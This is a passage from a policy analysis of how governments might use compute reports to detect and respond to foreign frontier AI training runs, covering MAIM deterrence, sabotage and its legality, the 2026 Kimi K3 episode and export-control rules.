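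Larger sites are harder to hide. Belfield expects that a frontier run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, which would be very hard to disguise. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 36 megawatts for 90 days. Malaysia's 117 data-centre projects could together demand about 23,500 megawatts, so the run would use around 0.15% of that. In a large industrial country, a factory could draw 36 megawatts without attracting attention. A developer might also spread the work over several smaller buildings, which would slow it somewhat.

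The 2026 power studies don't help much in estimating how often a government would find a training site that another government had deliberately hidden, because both tested whether inspectors could recognise training on equipment they could already measure. No published field trial appears to have measured this detection rate, so any precise figure is mostly guesswork.

A 10^27 FLOP limit would be harder to break secretly than a 10^26 FLOP limit. A hidden site would need about 325,000 H100s and 360 megawatts to exceed the higher limit in 90 days, or a quarter of the chips and power if it ran for a year. The inspecting government would still have to decide how to respond to suspicious but inconclusive evidence. It could ask for a special inspection, but if the other government refused, only its own restrictions and deterrence would remain.

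## Threatening or disrupting a foreign training run

If a foreign government refuses both limits and inspections, some strategists would threaten to sabotage the training run, and carry out the threat if the developer doesn't stop. The best-known case for this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most frontier training runs are meant to produce far less capable AI, so the argument may not apply to a run revealed by a compute report.

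### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear arms. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't. They would also have to worry that it might lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project rather than wait for it to succeed, and a state that expected this would not attempt it.

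Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally hostilities that go beyond AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that gives its author's own view, says a state might start with milder measures to give the target a chance to back down and to find out whether it needs stronger ones.

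States have previously sabotaged technologies they feared. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states are willing to use sabotage, but they are weaker evidence that it works. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and North Korea has nuclear weapons despite the sabotage.

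Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should, and estimates how likely the prediction is. He uses the United States as the target because it leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. This is a rough figure, since lowering each estimate by ten points gives 15% and raising each by ten gives 39%.

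If American officials declare that sabotaging a dangerous training run is legitimate, they give China the same justification for sabotaging American runs. American companies would have more to lose because their projects are more advanced.

### What a compute report can add

MIRI's essay tests MAIM against seven conditions from the older literature on deterrence. For an official with a compute report, they come down to four needs:

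| What deterrence needs | What a compute report supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visible progress | Size of the cluster, sometimes the start of heavy use | What the model can do; what state-run clusters are doing |
| A recognised red line | A measurement, if the line is drawn in chips or FLOP | The rival's understanding of where the line is |
| A credible threat | Nothing | The ability and the will to act |
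| A way to stop | Signs that a rented cluster has gone quiet | Proof that the work hasn't moved; confidence that the attacks will end |

A red line is an action that will trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to draw it at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A compute report is poorly suited to detecting this, because thousands of copies of a finished model writing code and designing experiments are doing inference, and from outside they could look like a busy chatbot service.

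MIRI's essay proposes earlier red lines, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Compute reporting would be much more useful for enforcing a line on concentration, because it measures that directly. But a red line based on cluster size would be stable only if it bound both sides, and American companies would probably cross it first. The essay acknowledges that such a regime would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits.

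Compute reports also miss the kind of project that MAIM's proponents worry about most, a model that the Chinese government trains at its own site on Chinese chips. Officials would have to rely on intelligence to find such a project and learn its purpose. There may be good records when a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, but sabotage would be pointless in that case because the operator can close the account.

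AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects more broadly that states can't observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state would first have to threaten a response to something it can't detect without those inspections.

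More information about a project's plans might not settle the matter either. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise built around a Chinese AI "moonshot", participants had to judge whether the technical claims implied by the programme's timeline were true. An official looking at a large cluster has the same problem and less information.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

How effective a threat has to be depends on what the other side hopes to gain. As a simple model, let *G* be the value a government places on success, *q* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* the cost of trying and failing compared with never trying. The government goes ahead if

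(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *C*

The threat of sabotage deters a foreign training run only if the probability that sabotage works, *q*, is greater than *G* / (*G* + *C*), where *G* is the gain from a successful run and *C* is the loss from a failed one. If the gain is nine times the loss, sabotage must work more than 90% of the time.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that even a credible threat might fail, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the model, *C* is then close to zero, and sabotage has to be almost certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful, because a rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less risky methods if other states threatened only the riskiest ones. Their reply is reasonable, but it supports only the smaller claim that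 threats can slow and steer a project, not that they prevent it.

A state could instead increase *C* by threatening things unrelated to the project. MIRI's essay describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which penalizes it even if it succeeds. Punishment carries a much greater risk of war. Cautious leaders might give in at a lower *q* than the formula suggests, but frightened ones might take the risk.

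Sabotage would probably not set a developer back much, according to the essay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If the developer in the earlier examples lost 11% of its 32,500 H100s on day 30 of a 90-day run, it would finish about a week late, plus any time spent on repairs. In the war games the essay's author has seen, sabotage slowed both sides but never halted development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

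Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and make a developer less competitive. Their argument is strongest for the enormous sites that future projects may need and weaker for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs so little power that a determined government could move it to a protected building or divide it among several.

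Protecting AI projects could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. MAIM's proponents therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might even prefer companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. But leaving a company open to foreign intelligence services also makes it easier for criminals to steal from.

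### Escalation and mistakes

Hendrycks and Khoja report that one critic, David Abecassis, argues automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. They cite projections of months to years. BIS may not learn of a shipment until a month after it happens, a delay that might be tolerable if the process takes two years but not if it takes three weeks.

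A developer can also approach a red line gradually, adding chips and automating a little more of its research every month without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison only partly fits because everyone would notice a national blackout, while experts could argue for months about whether a laboratory had automated its research.

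Rehman and his colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but say that any race to superintelligence would create this danger and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce it. The race is probably dangerous in itself, as they say, but open threats may not make it safer, because officials who have publicly promised to act may feel obliged to do so on weak evidence. A provider can reopen a wrongly closed cloud account the next day, but a government can't undo an attack on a data centre that was only being used to recommend videos.

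Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* rejects the analogy with nuclear deterrence, and he and Delaney have pointed out that the victim of a cyberattack may not know who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a developer whoever the attacker is. But they also say that early, limited attacks can signal that the developer has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor signal because the victim may mistake it for a software fault, or blame and retaliate against the wrong country.

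### Legal limits in peacetime

Of the escalating responses available to a government, espionage is the easiest to defend legally because international law has no general ban on it. The target country can still prosecute any spies it catches.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against other states. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A missile strike on a data centre is clearly a use of force, so a government could break the law just by threatening one.

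Cyber sabotage is harder to classify, and its legal status depends largely on its effects. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study of cyber warfare, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed equipment. It records disagreement among its experts about whether Stuxnet was serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to self-defence. Corrupting a model without damaging hardware would probably not be a use of force. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced another state in matters the state is entitled to decide for itself. Governments also disagree about whether smaller cyber operations violate sovereignty. France says they can, while Britain recognises no rule on sovereignty separate from the ban on intervention.

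A state that sabotaged a training run would therefore need a legal justification, and the usual two fit badly:

- **Self-defence.** Article 51 of the Charter allows it "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is neither. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.
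- **Countermeasures.** A state may respond to another's breach of international law with proportionate measures that would otherwise be illegal, provided they don't involve force. But no treaty forbids anyone to train a large model, so there is no breach to respond to. An agreed limit on training would change that.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Even if this prediction about future law came true, it would not cover an ordinary frontier model several months behind the American ones.

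Sabotaging a data centre in a third country, such as one in Johor, Malaysia, would also violate the host country's rights no matter who was renting the chips, and it could harm the other tenants. Under American law, a covert operation needs a written finding by the president and notice to the intelligence committees of Congress, so the officials who receive compute reports could not order one.

### No government has announced such a policy

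No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM or threatened to sabotage a foreign training run. Secret preparations are possible, but a threat can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. MAIM's proponents write in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the United States would have to clarify its position on destabilising foreign projects.

Some American analysts want the government to prepare this option. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that officials rehearse responses to a Chinese push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match humans at a wide variety of tasks, and work out when and how Washington would intervene. It also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, which compute reports could help with. But the study questions whether building AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance.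 If it would not, the main reason for risking a war over a training run is much weaker.

Researchers at RAND have studied the risks of preventive war over AI and the alternatives to it. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what could tempt a state to fight to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. A government that followed this advice could use a compute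 report to decide which defences it needs first, and would have less reason to act hastily on a mistaken report.

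## How the United States responded to Kimi K3 in 2026

US officials faced many of these choices after the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. Six days later, the White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model and using American chips that Chinese companies may not buy. The remote access rule, which press reports had linked to K3 since August, took effect on 19 November.

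### Warnings before the launch

The Commerce Department already had a draft rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, according to Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*. A Thai distributor expected American officials to ask who imported the chips and whether Chinese customers would use them. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported late that month that the administration was easing its technology controls while it looked for leverage in trade talks. In March 2026 the department announced a tiered licensing system for AI chips, then withdrew it little more than a week later after the American AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. The department didn't issue a licence requirement for Thailand until November 2026.

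Officials also had reasons to watch Moonshot. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. In April the State Department sent a cable that named Moonshot and told US diplomats to raise the issue abroad. Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, had also described the company's work on model design and training at an Nvidia conference in California in March. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) traces K3 to that work. An official who followed the talk could have guessed that a large model was coming, but not where Moonshot would train it.

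### The accusation of 22 July

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation in a post on X. The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* quotes most of it. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips, from the Blackwell generation, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

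He explained how the government knew this only by writing "We have information". The information could have come from intelligence, a company's tip or an exporter's records. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) pointed out the same day that he had published no evidence.

Kratsios's post didn't name a Thai data centre or say which models Moonshot had trained in Thailand, but some press accounts reported it as a claim that Moonshot had trained K3 there. His two claims about chips also raise different legal questions. Anyone who supplied GB300 servers to Moonshot needed a licence. In July 2026, many companies still believed that renting out chips in Thailand was lawful, and BIS didn't say publicly until November that its 2023 rule had forbidden it.

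Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded". No Thai company appears to have answered it. In May, the Bangkok company SiamAI denied exporting AI servers to China, according to The Standard's *Thailand's SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China*, but it was responding to earlier smuggling allegations.

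Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee writing on his own account, gave the most specific rebuttal. He joked that, since Fable had become public on 1 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

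Xian makes a good argument against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last weeks of training, when developers refine a model on much less data. The window may also have been longer than 15 days. AsiaOne reports that the US government had Fable withdrawn about a month before K3's launch, which suggests that some customers could use it before July.

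A week after the post, The Information gave a different account of the hardware. According to a summary by Asianet Newsable, *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot had reportedly trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, rented from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single one had enough. Its engineers then improved the network between the data centres. The summary doesn't give their location, so they could have been in China, Thailand or both. The report supports the claim that Moonshot used restricted chips, but it relies on unnamed sources.

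### What a compute report would have shown

No public account of the case mentions a compute report, and no American rule required one at the time. The rule the Biden administration planned might not have produced one either, because K3 may have been too small.

A common estimate of the compute in a main training run is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text, and active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. Moonshot's earlier K2 model used 32 billion of its 1 trillion. If K3 uses the same share, it has about 90 billion active parameters, and training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Both inputs are guesses, but even if each were twice as high, the total would be about 6.5 × 10^25. That is well above the European threshold of 10^25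 and still below the 10^26 in Biden's order, unless later reinforcement learning added a great deal.

On the lower figure, Moonshot would have needed about 2,300 Blackwell chips for 90 days. That many chips come to roughly 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold in the remote access rule. The newer rule would therefore have applied to a run that the older one probably missed. (If Chinese providers really couldn't supply enough Blackwells individually, either the run was larger than this or the chips were very scarce.)

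Who owned the chips matters as much as the threshold:

| Where Moonshot might have trained K3 | Report under the US cloud proposal of 2024 | Records under the 2026 rule, had it applied earlier |
|---|---|---|
| A Thai company's own data centre | None | Customer checks that should name Moonshot or an intermediary |
| An American cloud company in Thailand, or its reseller | Yes, if the run reached the threshold | The same checks, plus monthly shipment reports |
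| Data centres in China with smuggled chips | None | None, or false ones |

Moonshot might also have had to notify the European Commission if it planned to offer K3 in the EU, but the Commission could not enforce that duty until August, a few weeks after the launch.

Under the generous assumptions that the run began on 1 March and that a provider had to report it within 15 days, the US government would have known by 16 March, four months before Kratsios's post. The report would have given officials a name, a place and an amount of compute while they could still take the chips away. It would not have included evidence of distillation, which is found in Anthropic's customer records.

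### Blacklist, sanctions or a new rule

Kratsios announced no consequences. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Fox Business that the government could sanction foreign companies for stealing American models. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, without giving details. On 22 July, Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist for Moonshot. As of early December, the government appears to have imposed neither.

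Putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, would probably have changed little, since Moonshot, like Z.ai, already needed a licence for advanced chips. Sanctions could have hurt it more, because they can bar Americans from dealing with a company and make banks elsewhere reluctant to serve it, and Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. The Treasury administers sanctions, so Bessent didn't need the Commerce Department. But he would have needed a case for theft that the government was willing to defend, and a president willing to offend Beijing shortly before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

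The debate in Washington about banning Chinese models also resumed. On the day of the accusation, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that American companies should be free to use them.

By August the administration was preparing a broader rule on remote access to computing power. The Information reported that the rule would target computing power in Thailand and Singapore, that K3 was one of the main reasons for it, and that the Commerce Department might show it to trade groups in September. According to Tom's Hardware, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie said it was "widely acknowledged" that the department couldn't enforce a rule on remote access, so officials probably knew about this legal weakness three months before they published the rule.

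### Treasury against Commerce

Officials inside the government argued mostly about Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for chip diversion, rather than K3. But the same officials had to decide on both, and worry about trade with China held them back in both cases.

Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* relays an Axios account citing six senior sources. President Trump reportedly approved action against suspected chip diversion at least three times in 2026 (in May, in August and on 5 November), but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler resisted. At the November meeting, Bessent and the heads of State, Defense and the trade office wanted restrictions, while Lutnick warned of a trade war. Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with Bessent, and then said "Let's get it done". As he left the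 Oval Office, Lutnick reportedly proposed drawing up options, and the others told him that the president had already decided.

A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The rest of the story comes from unnamed people, and people who leak details of a dispute usually favor one side. But Bessent made part of the dispute public on 13 November, when he said that his department, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and that "Commerce has the pen", according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

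In theory, Commerce could have lost a vote on the listing, because Treasury, State and Defense would have had three of the five votes if Treasury took part. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the list, so it can slow a decision that it might not be able to block.

When BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written it, WilmerHale notes. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called this distancing unprecedented and thought it sent a confusing signal to companies, allies and China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. Kessler's name was still on the rule, and his staff have to enforce it. Because BIS distanced itself from the rule, a data-centre operator deciding whether to give up a Chinese tenant may wonder how strictly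 his staff will enforce it.

K3 helps explain why the administration wanted a rule, but it explains the timing less well. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after revelations about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. He has denied knowing of any espionage, and China has denied the spying allegations. His departure removed the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls and put Lutnick under pressure over Megaspeed. Had he stayed, the rule might well have waited until after the Shenzhen summit.

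### What the delays cost

| Delay | Length | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| From the 2025 draft on Thailand to the rule | About 16 months | Exporters could ship Blackwells to most Thai buyers without a country licence |
| From Kratsios's post to the rule | 120 days | Time for one 90-day training run |
| From the rule to the deadline for existing services | 90 days | Time for another |

Only the first delay could have affected K3. Nvidia began shipping GB300s in quantity in the second half of 2025, so a licence requirement that autumn would have come before most of them could reach Thailand. The requirement would have made no difference if Moonshot trained K3 inside China.

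By the time Kratsios wrote his post, K3 was finished, and Moonshot had announced that it would publish the weights on 27 July, 115 days before the rule took effect. No chip restriction could have recalled the model, and even an order issued on 22 July would have left only five days to persuade Moonshot to withhold the weights.

The later delays matter for K4, K3's successor. Moonshot was reportedly already seeking more Blackwells for it in July. A tenant that kept its chips from 22 July until the February deadline would have 210 days, enough for two 90-day training runs. It is unknown whether Moonshot has such a rental contract abroad.

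Moonshot may have obtained some chips inside China. Bloomberg saw financing documents for an August deal in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with Nvidia B300s, another restricted Blackwell chip, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that the servers belong to a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor, and that this company bought them from one that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. The records no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked about them.

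If the deal is real, it came too late for K3 and is too small for a K4. Assuming the usual eight chips per server, it would provide 256 chips, which at the B200's speed would need about 500 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot would be paying $64.8 million, about 350% above the American rate, for capacity that would cost roughly $14 million in the United States. That suggests export controls make training much more expensive for Chinese developers even when they fail to keep the chips out. The remote access rule does little to stop such deals. The Institute for Progress expected smuggling to supply 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

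### Beijing's reply

On 17 November the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the rule, according to its statement in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both ministries said the rule went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed.

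They probably meant an informal bargain. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes it as the United States holding back on new technology controls in return for a steady supply of Chinese minerals. Parts of the bargain had been explicit. In November 2025, Washington suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies after China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) explains. Factories need these magnets for electric motors and many other products. American officials complained before the rule came out that magnets were still arriving too slowly, so neither side thought the other was fully keeping the bargain.

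China could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire on 27 November. It is unclear whether it did. The wider truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Trump and Xi met as planned on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and were conspicuously friendly. A day later Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed. This reassured Beijing that Washington would go no further for now, without conceding anything. Lutnick's fear of a trade war looks exaggerated so far, but the evidence covers only a few weeks, and Beijing could wait to retaliate until the truce comes up for renewal.

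### Investors and data centres

Shares in two Chinese AI developers fell on 17 November, MiniMax by as much as 6.5% and Z.ai by as much as 6.8%. Moonshot was not publicly listed. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% as investors bet on more demand for Chinese chips. In July, K3 had pushed semiconductor shares down around the world. The November figures are the largest moves within a single day, so they reflect traders' initial expectations and are weak evidence of how much training the rule will prevent.

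The rule affected data centres quickly, and the effect may go beyond what it requires. *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, in The Thaiger, cites a Financial Times report of 26 November that Nvidia had stopped authorising server deliveries to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Dell and Supermicro had told customers there not to expect their orders. It was unclear how long the pause would last or whether it covered American-owned buyers, who are exempt from the new country licence.

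Thailand has more than 60 data centres in operation and about 30 under construction. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government would scrutinise operators that import high-end chips and act against any that re-export them. She warned that new projects might not be finished without American approval, while existing sites could be less affected. Malaysia told companies to follow the American rules if they wanted to stay in the market, and Singapore planned to negotiate trusted access for its own companies.

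In late November the US government had still not clearly explained how cloud providers should apply for a licence, according to the Thai newspaper Thairath. The 90-day period had already begun, so an operator with a large Chinese tenant had to either prepare an application without clear instructions or reduce the tenant's capacity before February.

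## Choosing among the responses and putting them in order

The US government accused Moonshot after Kimi K3 was finished, when few responses could still affect the model. An official who learns of a training run in its first month has more options, but their order matters almost as much as the choice among them, because using one can spoil another. Closing the developer's account may cut off the records that revealed the run, and a public accusation can ruin a private request to the host country.

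### The responses side by side

| Response | What officials need to know | How fast it acts | Which run it affects | Can they reverse it? | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, test and strengthen defences | That a capable model may be coming | Days for warnings, months for repairs | None, but it reduces harm from the finished model | Yes | The government and operators of exposed systems |
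| License a rental with conditions | Who controls the tenant and how much it rents | Weeks or months | Current run if early, and later ones | Yes | Data centre and tenant |
| Cut off rented compute | The same, plus good evidence of frontier training | Hours if the provider agrees, otherwise up to 90 days | Current run if early | Mostly, but customers may not return | Data centre, its lenders and the tenant |
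| Refuse chip exports | Where the chips are going and who will use them | At once for shipments, a year or more for models | Later runs | Yes, but exported chips stay abroad | Chip companies and their buyers |
| Put a company on the Entity List | Its name and specific facts about its work | Weeks to months | Mostly later runs | Yes, by unanimous vote | The company and its suppliers |
| Prosecute smugglers | Proof of a crime | Years | Later runs | Hardly | Defendants |
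| Limit access to the European market | That the developer offers the model there | Weeks or months | Release of the finished model | Yes | The developer and European users |
| Ask the host country to act | Evidence of a local offence or a shared interest | Days to years | Either | Depends on the host | The host country |
| Talk to the developer's government | Enough to raise the subject without exposing a source | Months or longer | Mostly later runs | Yes, but an exposed source stays exposed | Intelligence agencies, and whoever pays for concessions |
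| Threaten or sabotage the project | Near certainty about the target and its purpose | Days to months | Current run, perhaps only briefly | No | People near the target, and many others if it escalates |

The reversibility column needs some caution, because withdrawing a measure may not undo other people's reactions to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended its presumption against selling China certain chips with a single notice, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but by then Chinese companies had spent years preparing to do without them.

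Some of the burden also falls on companies that no compute report would mention. The remote access rule tightens licensing for chips made by foreign foundries, depending on who designed the chips. According to Holland & Knight, designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", so their orders face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to China after the new restrictions. The article doesn't name the companies or the chips, so it is weak evidence of the scale of the disruption.

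Steps that reveal nothing should come first, and the steps that stop working soonest should set the timetable. For a 90-day run, that suggests the following procedure:

1. In the first few days, calculate the largest run the chips allow and find out who controls the customer. Start preparing tests and defences at the same time, since they need no proof and don't alert anyone.
2. Work back from the likely end of the run to the last date on which a cut-off would still be useful. In the earlier example, a cut-off on day 30 cost the developer about four and a half months, and one on day 80 only three weeks. Allowing for legal work, officials should decide by about day 40.
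3. Until then, ask only questions whose answers could change the decision, beginning with sources that won't warn the developer.
4. On the chosen date, decide whether to restrict, even if the evidence is incomplete.
5. Decide separately, and more slowly, about chip licences and the Entity List, because those mainly affect the developer's next model.

### Customers who leave

A provider's records help a government only while the customer stays. If reports regularly lead to closed accounts, customers will look for a provider that doesn't report, and some of them will have lawful reasons for wanting secrecy.

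SIIA (2024), an American trade association whose nearly 400 members include cloud companies, made this argument to BIS against the cloud proposal of January 2024. It said that customers regard their training plans as confidential and might move to foreign providers or to their own, less secure machines. Malicious users could stay by giving false names or renting through somebody else. If that is right, the duty would drive away honest customers while many dishonest ones stayed.

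SIIA also had practical objections. The draft covered any use that "could result" in the training of a dangerous model, but providers can't see what a customer's model can do. It was also unclear whether the draft covered fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Providers would so end up questioning nearly every customer and sending BIS far more data than its staff could use. These are good reasons to set a clear threshold in FLOP, and SIIA asked for technical criteria that providers can observe.

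The association's cost estimate of $2.5 billion a year is much less convincing. The association multiplied $48.6 billion of cloud revenue by 5.2%, the share of revenue that American banks spent on customer checks in 2019. The result is a guess at the cost of checking foreign customers in general, and reporting only the few dozen that can afford a frontier run would cost far less.

SIIA's legal objection is harder to answer. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers from giving the government a customer's name, address and payment details without legal process. SIIA argued that neither an executive order nor a regulation can override that law. If SIIA is right, even a well-drafted reporting rule would need legislation from Congress.

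Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, gave reasons to expect fewer customers to leave. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the global cloud market, which was worth roughly $180 billion, so a customer that left all three would have much less choice. American officials could also say that the duty would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies. Reports would have included a run's expected compute and its planned start and end dates, which would have been very useful for timing a response.

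Their market figures are reassuring about ordinary customers, who have little reason to leave over a rule that doesn't affect them. They are less reassuring about frontier developers, which have the money to build a data centre or pay a Chinese provider. Nobody can measure how many would have left, because the proposal apparently never became final. (Allison and Triolo had expected it to survive the complaints.)

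Punishment is also likely to drive away more customers than reporting alone. A developer may tolerate confidential reports to a government that rarely acts on them, much as most bank customers tolerate reports of large cash deposits. It is more likely to leave after seeing a competitor lose access to thousands of chips because of a report. A government can limit these departures by publishing its grounds for cutting off access and acting on them sparingly. But if it never acts, the reports serve only as early warning.

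### Moving to chips that produce no foreign records

Restrictions can reduce what outsiders know about a developer even when they also reduce what it can train. A developer that leaves an American provider for one in Singapore may still use Nvidia chips, which an exporter has a record of, but there is no such record if it moves to Huawei chips in China.

*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues that American controls have already sped up this shift. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters, but Huawei executives have said much the same about American policy.

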